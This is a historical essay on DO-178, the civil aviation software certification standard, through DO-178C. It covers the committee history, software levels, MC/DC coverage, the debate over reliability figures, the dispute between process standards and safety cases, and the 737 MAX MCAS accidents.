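# The history of DO-178, the airborne software standard, from 1982 to DO-178C

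## How aircraft software is approved, and the first two editions, 1980 to 1985

Aviation authorities use DO-178 to judge the software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US non-profit, publishes it, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12. It has had four editions: DO-178 in 1982, DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. A company writing software for an autopilot or an engine controller uses the standard to plan its work and decide what records to keep, and the authority then checks those records against it.

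Aviation authorities certify airplanes, engines and propellers, and they examine software only as part of the product that contains it (Elliott, 2011, *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this work in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union; Canada and China have their own authorities. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Authorities can also approve individual items of equipment under a Technical Standard Order (TSO), a minimum standard for one type of equipment, and the software inside them then goes through the same kind of review.

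For hardware, part of the evidence of safety is numerical. FAA guidance of 1988 required that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", and gave a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as a guide. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, repeats a derivation of this figure from a 1982 textbook. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁷ divided by 100, or 10⁻⁹, per hour.

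Nobody can show such a figure for a program. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure or work out from the history of its components. A program fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and it then fails every time the wrong combination of inputs and internal state comes up. One can still ask how often that combination will arise, but no practical amount of testing can show the answer. To support a median time to failure of n hours, Rushby explains, testers need to see roughly n hours without a failure, and 10⁹ hours is a little over 114,000 years. Running many copies at once, or running them faster than real time, shortens this by a factor of ten or a hundred at best. So authorities assign no failure probability to the software itself. They look at how the developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it, and they ask for more of this work where a failure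 would do more harm. Rushby was writing about the 1992 edition, but the same arithmetic applied in 1980. This evidence is indirect, because a record of careful work gives reason for confidence in a program but does not measure how often it will fail.

RTCA, originally the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, is made up of aeronautical organisations from American government and industry. Volunteers on its special committees (SC) write its documents by consensus, as EUROCAE's working groups (WG) do in Europe. The foreword to the third edition, RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), describes RTCA's findings as recommendations, which become government policy only if an agency with legal authority adopts them.

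The FAA gives the standard its legal standing through a short notice, Advisory Circular 20-115. It issued the first version in 1982 to draw attention to DO-178 and has reissued the circular for every edition since. The 2017 version, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, calls the method it describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but an applicant who chooses its method must follow it in all applicable respects.

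A manufacturer is therefore free to propose something else, but this would mean extra work. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to its own field offices, treats DO-178B as the normal case and warns that any other proposal may need new policy and guidance for each project. Few manufacturers seem to have wanted the extra work. According to RTCA, manufacturers and authorities worldwide were using DO-178A as their primary source of guidelines within a few years of its release.

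### DO-178, 1982

RTCA set up Special Committee 145, "Digital Avionics Software", in May 1980. EUROCAE's Working Group 12 had already begun a similar document, and by October 1980 it was ready to publish as ED-35, *Recommendations on Software Practice and Documentation for Airborne Systems*. EUROCAE held it back to write a common text with RTCA. RTCA published DO-178 in January 1982, and EUROCAE published ED-12 shortly afterwards. This account comes from the history that RTCA appended to DO-178B. Some later accounts give other dates. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) dates the first edition to both 1980 and 1982, but 1980 is the year the committee was set up.

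EUROCAE shelved a finished document and waited more than a year for a joint one. As a result, companies that sell aircraft and equipment on both sides of the Atlantic had a single text to follow, and EUROCAE and RTCA have issued matching editions ever since.

The committees wrote DO-178 while the methods were still unsettled, and they had to take a position on several issues before the field had agreed on them. These issues are among those listed as open in *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications* (Hitt, Webb and colleagues, 1983), a handbook on how to check digital avionics. Researchers at Battelle, a contract research organisation, drafted it with the FAA's technical centre between June 1981 and July 1982. It covers flight control computers, flight management computers, inertial reference systems and digital engine controllers, among much else. Its chapter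 on open issues starts with the definitions of "verification" and "validation", then covers the criticality of functions, the length of the regulators' review and standards for software documents.

DO-178 sorted software into three tiers of criticality. Software was critical if its failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, essential if its failure would leave the aircraft less capable or the crew less able to cope, and non-essential if its failure would have no significant effect on safety. The amount of verification depended on the tier. DO-178 also tied this work to the approvals that the law already provided for. Ribeiro and colleagues list type certification, TSO authorisation and the supplemental type certificate, which covers a modification to an existing design. Elliott considers this link to the regulations the edition's real achievement, along with giving applicants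 and authorities common ground for discussion.

His list of its faults is longer. DO-178 was a set of best practices whose intent applicants were supposed to meet. It gave them no specific objectives and no guidance on how to succeed. It did not discuss the software process, the sequence of activities that takes a team from requirements to tested code. It was also unclear which documents and records ("artifacts") an authority needed to see, so an applicant could do sensible work for two years and still not know whether its records were complete.

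Ribeiro and colleagues, like Elliott, call the 1982 text abstract, but they also quote an earlier writer who called it a "prescriptive" set of processes focused on documentation and testing. Both descriptions could be right. In a 2003 order, the FAA described the first two editions as collections of unrelated goal statements with an emphasis on documentation. Such a text can require a lot of documentation and testing without making clear what the documentation is meant to prove.

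All these judgements were made in hindsight. RTCA explained the revision only in general terms, saying that DO-178 should reflect the experience gained in certifying aircraft and engines. The timing is more informative, because RTCA's executive committee decided on a revision early in 1983, about a year after DO-178 was published.

### DO-178A, 1985

RTCA gave the task to a new committee, Special Committee 152, and published DO-178A in 1985. EUROCAE followed with ED-12A, which had the same technical content. Elliott describes the new edition as quite different from the old one. It set rigorous requirements for the software process and software production, and it required developers to document the process and keep a history of it. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, verification under DO-178 had depended on the criticality tier, and DO-178A introduced the idea that a developer's activities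 in general should vary with the criticality of each component.

A NASA project of the late 1980s shows what this meant for a team at the top tier. Engineers at the Research Triangle Institute, under contract to NASA's Langley Research Center, were writing guidance and control software for a simulated planetary lander in the last phase of its descent. NASA wanted well-made programs on which to study software errors, and it wanted to use and assess the DO-178A guidelines on the FAA's behalf. *GCS Plan for Software Aspects of Certification* (Shagnea, Lowman and Withers, 1990) sets out how the team meant to comply. Because no authority was going to certify the lander, the plan is evidence of how careful engineers interpreted DO-178A, but not of how strictly the FAA enforced it.

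The three tiers had become numbered levels: Level 1 for critical functions, Level 2 for essential and Level 3 for non-essential. Shagnea and colleagues give a flight control system as an example of Level 1 and an on-board toilet flush as an example of Level 3. Their own program had eleven functions. They first rated two of these, communications processing and temperature sensor processing, as essential, but then raised both to critical because either could corrupt the computer's memory and so damage the critical functions that shared it.

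To keep the lower rating, the team would have needed a partition, a barrier that stops one piece of software from interfering with another. The FAA required a justification for any partition between functions of different levels. With everything at Level 1, the team had no partition to justify, but it had to do Level 1 work on a temperature sensor. The example also shows that a function's level depended on how it could affect other functions as well as on its purpose.

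DO-178A required a Level 1 project to produce a set of documents, numbered 1 to 14, that described what the team had done and why. Document 1 was an index that recorded the change history of all the others. The next documents were the specification, the design description, the programmer's manual, and plans for configuration management (keeping control of versions) and quality assurance. The code had three numbers, one each for the printed listing, the source code and the executable program. Document 11 was the verification plan.

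The team wrote two of the documents mainly for the FAA. In number 14, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, it described early in the project what it intended to do. In number 10, the Accomplishment Summary, it went through those intentions at the end and showed that it had carried out each one. Applicants now had a list of what to submit, which they had lacked in 1982.

The team also kept its auditors separate from its programmers. The quality assurance manager was an outside consultant who did not report to the project leader, so that the auditors could inspect the work freely.

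DO-178A was vague about how much testing was enough. It asked for tests that exercised the program's logic and computations but, as the FAA noted in 2003, gave no criterion for how extensively they should exercise the program's structure. One supplier might run every branch of its code and another only a fraction of them, and both could claim to have followed the standard. The first two editions also had no provision for qualifying software tools, which means showing that a program used to build or check other software can be trusted.

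Even the FAA found the middle level, Level 2, hard to assess. When the 1992 edition replaced the three levels with five, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect, the agency had to decide which new levels the older approvals would satisfy. In its 2003 order, the FAA accepted Level 2 software automatically for levels C and below, but for level B only if further analysis supported it. In its 2017 circular, it accepted the same software for level B as well. Level 2 had covered such a wide range of consequences, with such loose testing criteria, that either decision was defensible.

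DO-178A caused the most trouble for companies that had not used the standard before. According to Elliott, many new companies began to make avionics containing software but lacked the experience to understand how to comply. Entire projects failed because applicants and authorities had different ideas of what was required. The authorities also differed widely from region to region, which undid some of the benefit of a common text. Experienced suppliers could fill the gaps in DO-178A from earlier dealings with their certification office, but a newcomer had only the text and might learn late in a project that the office interpreted it differently.

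Elliott is the only source for the failed projects. He names no companies and does not say how many projects failed, and his account is a few lines on a slide written about 25 years after DO-178A came out. The disagreements over meaning are better supported. When the FAA formally asked for a new committee in early 1989, RTCA recorded two reasons for revising the text: advances in software technology that Special Committee 152 had not foreseen, and "differing interpretations" in some crucial areas.

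## DO-178B: the 1992 rewrite and the questions it left

Before acting on the FAA's request, RTCA consulted a small group from the airlines, the pilots' association, business aviation, the communications company ARINC and the FAA. The group reviewed the experience with DO-178A and recommended a new committee, and in the autumn of 1989 RTCA set up Special Committee 167 (SC-167).

SC-167's terms of reference, which RTCA reprinted at the back of DO-178B, required the committee to recommend "suitably rigorous techniques" and to write a document that would still fit as methods of design, coding and testing changed. These requirements are hard to meet together, because rigour is easiest to enforce when a document names specific techniques, but doing so soon makes it out of date.

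The terms then listed eleven areas for review. Some came from problems with DO-178A: whether its levels were adequate, how to demonstrate compliance objectively, which documents applicants should deliver, and where the system designers' work ended and the software team's began. Others reflected changes in the industry. Companies were reusing old software, buying off-the-shelf software and relying on software tools, and some no longer followed the sequence of work that DO-178A implied.

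EUROCAE re-established WG-12 to work with the new committee. Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired SC-167, and Daniel Hawkes of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) chaired WG-12. Five joint groups each took one area: the document as a whole, system issues, software development, verification, and configuration management and quality assurance. Most members came from manufacturers, suppliers and authorities, but they also included academics such as Nancy Leveson and Bev Littlewood, and A. Shagnea, who had helped to plan NASA's lander project under DO-178A. In November 1990 the authorities' software specialists also began to meet separately, as the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), to bring a consistent position to the drafting.

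The work took three years. Just after the foreword, RTCA printed a page with nothing on it but a dictionary definition of "consensus".

### Levels and objectives

RTCA published DO-178B on 1 December 1992 and called it "a complete rewrite of DO-178A". The new text divides the work into processes. Planning comes first, then development, which runs from requirements through design and coding to integration with the hardware. Verification, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority run alongside these. For each process, the text gives objectives, activities that would achieve them, and the evidence a developer should keep. One objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Developers may choose any life cycle, provided they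 define in advance when one process may start from the results of another. Since no law makes the guidelines mandatory, the committee avoided the words "shall" and "must".

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level. To determine the level, engineers begin with a system safety assessment, in which they list the ways a system can fail and grade each by its consequences for the aircraft. They then set the software's level according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to, whether by stopping or by doing the wrong thing. In their conference presentation *DO-178C*, Brosgol and Comar (2010), two employees of the tool maker AdaCore, count the objectives for each level and mark those that require independence.

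| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 66 | 25 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 65 | 14 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 57 | 2 | Statement |
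| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience | 28 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on the aircraft's operation or the crew's workload | None | None | None |

In Elliott's examples, a fuel management system is level A if its failure could starve the engines. A fire monitor is level C if it could release suppressant gas into the cabin when there is no fire, and a database of navigation aids is level D if its loss would force a change of route.

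A component's software level also depends on the system's design. If any one of several components could cause the failure alone, all of them take the highest level. If several would have to fail together, at least one must keep that level, but the others may take the level for a simple loss of the function. If a designer adds a monitor to detect dangerous behaviour in a function, the function may drop to a lower level, but the monitor's software takes the level of the worst failure it guards against.

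Independence means someone other than the developer of an item verifies it, or a tool does an equivalent check. In quality assurance, it also means the authority to get problems corrected. Independence does not require an outside company.

The counts show where the committee thought extra effort was worthwhile. Forty of the 66 objectives at level A concern verification. Level A has only one more objective than level B, MC/DC test coverage, but it requires independence for eleven more objectives. The number of objectives drops sharply between levels C and D. A level D developer must still test the program against its high-level requirements, which state what the software should do, but no objective requires a source code review.

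### Structural coverage in one example

Testers working to DO-178B write their tests from the requirements, a method RTCA considered the most effective for finding errors. If a programmer adds code that no requirement mentions, no test will be written for it, so the team also measures which parts of the code the tests exercised. This is called structural coverage analysis, and the team must explain each gap it finds. If a test or a requirement is missing, the team adds it. If the code is dead, meaning that a design error has left it with no requirement and no way to run, the team removes it. If the code is there for another configuration of the aircraft, the team shows that it cannot run by accident.

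Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) stress in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that this differs from writing tests to fit the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever the code does as correct, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. DO-178B, unlike DO-178A, never mentions structural testing.

Brosgol and Comar illustrate the three measures with a fragment of a program:

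`if X>0 and Y=2 then Z := X+Y; end if;`

Here "X>0" and "Y=2" are conditions, and the two joined by "and" form a decision.

| Test | X>0 | Y=2 | Decision | Coverage reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=2 | True | True | True | Statement |
| X=0, Y=2 | False | True | False | Decision |
| X=1, Y=3 | True | False | False | MC/DC |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement. The first test does this, because the decision is true and the program performs the addition. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, and the second test supplies the false result. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays fixed. The first two tests show this for "X>0", since Y is 2 in both. The first and third show it for "Y=2".

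Suppose the requirement mentioned only X, and the programmer added "and Y=2" by mistake. Tests based on the requirement might leave Y at 2 throughout, achieving full statement and decision coverage without revealing the extra condition. Because the tests would fall short of MC/DC, the team would look for the reason and find a condition that no requirement explains.

MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination of *n* independent conditions takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues repeat a legend that some people once wanted every combination tested at level A. They also report how many conditions were in each logical expression in five level A units from two airplane models of the mid-1990s. Of these expressions, 16,491 had one condition and 2,262 had two, but at least one had 36 or more. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC needs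 at least 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion.

### Judging the process instead of the failure rate

DO-178B still assigned no failure rate to software. RTCA states that safety engineers cannot use software levels in their calculations as they use hardware failure rates. The committee examined methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification, hoping to set numerical requirements, but concluded that none gave results it could trust to the degree required.

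Plain testing would take far too long, and reliability growth models don't appear to shorten it enough. To use such a model, analysts record how the failure probability falls as testers find and remove each bug, fit a line to the record and extend it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight to 10⁻⁹ or less. On the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that probability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between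 45,000 and 680,000 years.

An applicant also cannot reach the figure by running several separately written versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. DO-178B accepts multiple versions as extra protection but notes that the degree of protection usually cannot be measured.

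Finelli and Littlewood were both members of SC-167, so the committee had expert advice on the point. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". DO-178B still allows an applicant to propose a reliability model, or seek some credit for a program's service record, if the authority accepts the reasoning.

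Gérard Ladier of Airbus, who had sat on the committee for the French manufacturer Aerospatiale, defended the approach at a conference in 2003. Brosgol and Comar quote him as saying that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in a finished system. He argued that because assessing the product cannot guarantee that it is dependable, one needs assurance about the process that made it: "You can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe". This is a good argument for controlling the process, since careless work is likely to leave errors. But careful work can leave errors too, and the argument does not establish that it leaves few enough of them.

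John Rushby put the weakness more sharply in 2006: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) sets out the objection in full. Guidance to the airworthiness rules gives tolerable failure rates per hour of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. DO-178B's objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels have more of them, but this doesn't explain why more evidence that a program is correct should mean that it fails less often.

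Rushby thinks the gap can be closed, with an idea he takes from Littlewood and others. More evidence of correctness makes it more probable that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification gives no credit for the second factor and in effect assumes that an imperfect program will fail. Assurance must then come from the process alone, and at level A the probability of imperfection would have to be about 10⁻⁹. Rushby does not believe it is that low. When he wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software, but software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents, and the programs involved had flown for far less than 10⁹ hours. He suggests a real failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse.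 If the heavy testing of complete aircraft keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, level A may reduce the probability of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴.

Rushby offers these rough guesses only as plausible, and the objection does not depend on them. The committee was right that it could not justify a number, but an authority that approves a level A program still accepts that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. DO-178B gives no argument that meeting its 66 objectives justifies that belief.

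### Clarifications without new guidance

The argument over failure rates made little difference to developers' daily work. Their complaints were about cost, paperwork and meaning. According to Johnson, every document, review, analysis and test needed evidence, usually an archived checklist, that someone had checked it for accuracy and completeness. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to the lack of information about MC/DC.

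MC/DC is easy to get wrong. Brosgol and Comar's slides offer two sets of three tests for the example above, and each set includes the case where X>0 and Y=2 are both false. Neither set meets DO-178B's definition, because each lacks a pair of tests for one of the two conditions in which only that condition changes and the outcome also changes.

Under DO-178B, each appearance of a condition in a decision counts as a separate condition, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" has four. The definition of MC/DC requires changing each condition while holding the others fixed, but the two As always change together. CAST addressed this problem in a 2001 paper that accepted masking MC/DC, a form in which other conditions may change between two tests as long as the decision's logic prevents them from affecting the result.

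By then CAST was doing more than preparing for committee meetings. The authorities had found that many projects did not comply with DO-178B and that their own assessments varied widely. CAST introduced a common set of four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and the final results, so that developers would learn of problems in time to correct them. It also began issuing position papers in 1998 and had issued 21 by the end of 2004. Some dealt with ambiguous wording, including one on what counts as a "decision". Others covered techniques on which the 1992 text gave little or no guidance, such as object-oriented programming and automatic code generation. The papers gave developers a good idea of what the authorities were thinking, but they were neither policy nor guidance.

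Techniques that DO-178B doesn't describe were awkward to use because the standard allows an alternative method only if it satisfies the objectives. Judging whether it does requires knowing what each objective is for, and Rushby points out that the text seldom explains this. MC/DC, for example, could serve to make testing thorough, to force developers to write very detailed requirements, or to expose code that can never run. A substitute might serve only the first purpose. Elliott, listing complaints about DO-178B in 2011, went further and called MC/DC a specific means of compliance that left no feasible alternative.

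RTCA and EUROCAE asked another joint committee, SC-190/WG-52, to clarify DO-178B. The committee issued DO-248 in 1999, a second version in 2000 and the last, RTCA's *Final Annual Report for Clarification of DO-178B* (DO-248B), in October 2001. The final report has 154 pages and, according to Brosgol and Comar, corrects 12 errors in DO-178B, answers 76 frequently asked questions and adds 15 discussion papers. Developers had worked with the structural coverage objective for about eight years before the second version gave the reasoning behind it in print. An answer quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues explains that the drafters of DO-178B had realised that tests based on requirements could not rule out unintended functions, and that coverage analysis was a technically feasible remedy.

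The same committee also produced DO-278, which adapts DO-178B to systems for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management. DO-178B covers only software on board, but software on the ground or in a satellite can also endanger an aircraft. Five of DO-278's six assurance levels correspond to DO-178B's levels A to E. The other, AL4, falls between C and D.

SC-190/WG-52 could write new guidance for ground systems, but not for airborne software. DO-248B could explain what an objective meant and correct minor errors in its wording, but adding an objective, dropping one or accepting a different kind of evidence in its place required a new edition of DO-178.

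## How the joint committee agreed on DO-178C, 2004 to 2011

RTCA and EUROCAE first set up an ad hoc committee to decide what a revision should cover. It collected open issues in a spreadsheet and drafted terms of reference. In December 2004 the two organisations approved a joint committee, Special Committee 205 and Working Group 71 (SC-205/WG-71), to do the work. According to Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018), the joint committee first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011. This update, as Holloway and Graydon call it, took more than twice as long as SC-167's three-year rewrite of the whole standard.

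Jim Krodel from the United States and Gérard Ladier of Airbus, who in 2003 had defended DO-178B's reliance on process, co-chaired the committee. Anyone could join, according to Brosgol and Comar. The committee held two plenary meetings a year, alternating between the United States and Europe. About 110 people took part regularly in 2009, roughly half from each side of the Atlantic, and some plenaries drew more than 200. Most participants came from manufacturers and their suppliers, authorities and other government agencies, or software tool vendors.

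Seven subgroups drafted the text. One put the documents together and another worked through the list of issues. The other five covered tool qualification, model-based development, object-oriented technology, formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), and ground systems and safety.

The plenary accepted a text only with "almost-unanimity", so a determined minority could hold up a change and leave the existing wording in place. Dewi Daniels, who sat on the committee, compared its methods with those behind a British defence standard. In *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee*, Daniels (2011) asks whether large teams that consider every point of view produce better standards than small teams that can keep a text coherent.

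*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) gives the terms of reference in full. Frédéric Pothon co-led the subgroup on tools. The committee was to deal with new software techniques, tie software work more clearly to the system safety process, and gather into one agreed document the guidance that authorities had scattered across CAST papers and FAA orders. It was to do this "without raising the bar". The sponsors saw no need to make compliance harder because they thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between the effort it demanded and the confidence it gave.

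The terms also required the committee to write down the reason for each objective in DO-178B. The plan was to do this early so that members could consult the reasons when they argued about the text, but Pothon reports that the subgroup finished too late for that. Holloway and Graydon's account helps explain the delay. Members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective applied at one software level and not at another.

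### Process standard or safety case

On 5 April 2005, within weeks of the first meeting, C. Michael Holloway of NASA asked on the committee's e-mail forum whether the committee was heading in the right direction. He wrote that standards outside the United States were moving away from prescribing processes and towards requiring "cogent arguments for safety", a trend he thought was good. DO-178B had some features of the newer standards, but he considered it mostly prescriptive and increasingly hard to justify on technical grounds.

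Holloway was describing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 requires one. Under DO-178B, the developer of a level A autopilot shows that its tests achieved MC/DC, along with the other 65 objectives, and does not have to explain why this makes the autopilot safe enough. Under 00-56, the developer makes claims about the system's safety, presents evidence for them and explains how the evidence supports them, and the regulator has to judge that reasoning.

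Martyn Thomas of the software company Praxis supported Holloway on 10 August and went further. He called the relationship between a development process and the properties of the finished system "simply too weak to justify any confidence" in its safety. He wanted developers to state safety requirements with mathematical rigour, and wanted certification to depend on a mathematically sound argument that the delivered system met them.

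The committee considered two options, which Brosgol and Comar call "major surgery" and "minor surgery". Major surgery meant removing the prescriptive content from DO-178B and leaving a set of goals, with supplements for particular approaches. Minor surgery meant correcting and clarifying the core text and using supplements only where a new technique would replace or add to what the core prescribed.

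The committee chose to make only small changes, mainly because DO-178B worked. No one had died in commercial aviation because of software certified to level A. Experience with safety cases had been mixed. Adopting them would require developers and regulators to learn a different way of thinking, and safety cases tended to consider hazards one at a time, although most accidents have several causes.

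These were good practical reasons for caution, but they did not address Thomas's argument. Aircraft can have an excellent safety record even if the link between process and product is weak, as long as something else keeps them safe.

### Whether DO-178B works

The clean record that Rushby noted in 2011 still held when Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, put the number of certified jets in service at more than 22,000. Holloway criticized the approach but agreed about the record, and in *Making the Implicit Explicit* he adds that software has prevented accidents. Warning systems that depend heavily on software have nearly eliminated crashes in which a controllable aircraft is flown into the ground, which were once among the most common kinds of accident.

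It is much less clear that DO-178B deserves the credit. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of level A software, on differences between the levels, or on the value of any single objective. The one comparison he cites comes from Andy German, who published results from static analysis (examining code without running it) of avionics software for the Lockheed C-130J transport. In 2003 German reported "no significant difference in anomaly rates" between levels A and B, although one would hope that level A's requirements for MC/DC and more independent checks had some effect. But his results covered only one aircraft, and static analysis finds only certain kinds of fault. He did find differences between programming languages, with C the worst.

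Daniels proposed an experiment to collect the missing data. One team would take an existing open-source program and verify it to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the extra work for levels B and A in turn, and the researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. He did not want the lack of data to become an excuse for cutting objectives, arguing that if nobody knows why DO-178B works, a committee that removes an objective might remove one that matters. This supports making only small changes to the standard better than the safety record does, but it is an argument from ignorance and would also protect useless objectives.

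He also suspected that pilots had been compensating for failures in the automation. When an air data unit failed on a Boeing 777, the aircraft pitched unexpectedly, but the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a function that lowers the nose by moving the stabilizer on the tail when a sensor shows the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the air. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. A pilot could counter MCAS with the trim switches, but it acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS commanded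 the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which by itself requires only level C software. This rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the accident flights also set off a stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing had never tested repeated activation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had expected crews who did not know the system existed to respond correctly within three seconds. AVweb's *Review Panel* reported that an international panel had concluded that the FAA delegated too much of the certification to Boeing.

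None of this shows that the software departed from its requirements. In *Correctness by Construction*, a mailing-list discussion, Daniels (2020) counts the MAX crashes and the 1993 runway overrun of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw among accidents in which software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. In a message quoted by Ladkin (2020) in the same discussion, Daniels adds that Boeing's engineers seem to have considered only a single activation of MCAS.

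So the committee's premise holds in the narrow sense that software approved under the standard has rarely caused harm by failing to meet its requirements. The system safety process, which DO-178B and DO-178C leave to others, determines whether those requirements are safe. Holloway and Graydon point out that correct software is safe only if that process has put everything needed for safety into the requirements. The same process sets the software level, and if it sets the level too low, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them.

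The crashes only partly support the safety-case side. In a safety case for MCAS, Boeing would have had to defend its assumption about pilots, and a reviewer might have challenged it. But Boeing's assessment already rested on stated assumptions consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing could have repeated them in a safety case. Boeing's conventional assessment also treated the stabilizer's movement separately from the alarms that would accompany it, which is the same fault the committee's majority had found in safety cases.

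From 2012, with FAA support, Holloway tested his own criticism of the standard by trying to write down the argument implied by DO-178C. In his first classification, 21 of the 71 objectives for level A belonged to the main argument that the software is correct, 36 gave reasons for confidence in that argument, and 14 supplied context. Statement coverage, for example, belongs to the second group, because a program can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements.

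He and Graydon eventually judged the overall argument generally adequate in the abstract, given a sound safety process, but for many objectives they found no stated reason why meeting them supported the conclusion. They also thought it feasible to build an alternative to DO-178C entirely on such arguments. By 2018 the FAA was working on an optional approach based on a small set of "overarching properties".

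### How much of the text to change

Holloway's message of April 2005 had also criticised a directive that told the committee to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text", including the objectives, activities, software levels and document structure. Holloway expected the directive to keep the standard mostly prescriptive, whatever members decided about safety cases.

Others came to doubt the directive because the industry had changed so much. Tom Ferrell, a consultant who had helped to draft the terms of reference, wrote that he and his colleagues had "naively thought" a minimal update and a few supplements would be enough. He recalled in *Perspectives* (Ferrell, 2008) that DO-178B dated from a time when many companies still programmed in Ada and worked through a project in a fixed sequence. By 2008, C and C++ had largely replaced Ada, and many engineers generated code from models.

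The reply was that DO-178B's basic principles had proved their worth and the revision should not compromise them. After what Pothon calls "many procedural discussions", the committee's directive changed. Members were now to make the changes needed to address current practice and emerging trends and to let the text adapt as technology changed, while keeping it compatible with DO-178B. Pothon thinks the new wording fitted the original intent better.

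The new directive gave members more freedom to make changes, but they still had to show that each change met a documented need and brought a defined benefit. Before making a change, the committee had to consider its cost to industry and whether an explanation in a supporting document would settle the issue. Any proposal to alter the number of software levels had to go to the committee's governing body.

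The committee's treatment of timing shows how cautious its changes could be. Flight software has to finish its calculations on time, so developers need to know the longest that a piece of code can take to run. DO-178B placed this check under reviews and analyses of the source code. Pothon considers that acceptable for the days when programmers relied heavily on assembly language, but no longer. One proposal was to move the check to testing, since engineers often have to run the finished program to get an answer. After much discussion, the committee left the check where it was, but added a warning that reviews and analyses might not be enough and a requirement to assess the effects of the compiler, the linker and the hardware.

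### One document or two

The most bitter dispute was over whether to merge DO-178B with DO-278, its adaptation for air traffic and other ground systems. DO-278 had proposed the merger as the next step, and according to Ferrell the plenary repeatedly voted for it. He alleged that RTCA's Program Management Committee then overruled these votes at the urging of the SC-205 chair.

Ferrell reports that the FAA's members on the management committee expected different rules for ground and airborne software, because ground and space suppliers were less mature and might not meet the stricter airborne objectives. He found this disturbing and argued that less mature suppliers need stricter rules. He also warned that a maker of airborne equipment might demand the easier standard if its product did the same job as a ground system. He blamed politics and economics for the decision, called the committee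 "fundamentally broken" and asked for new leadership.

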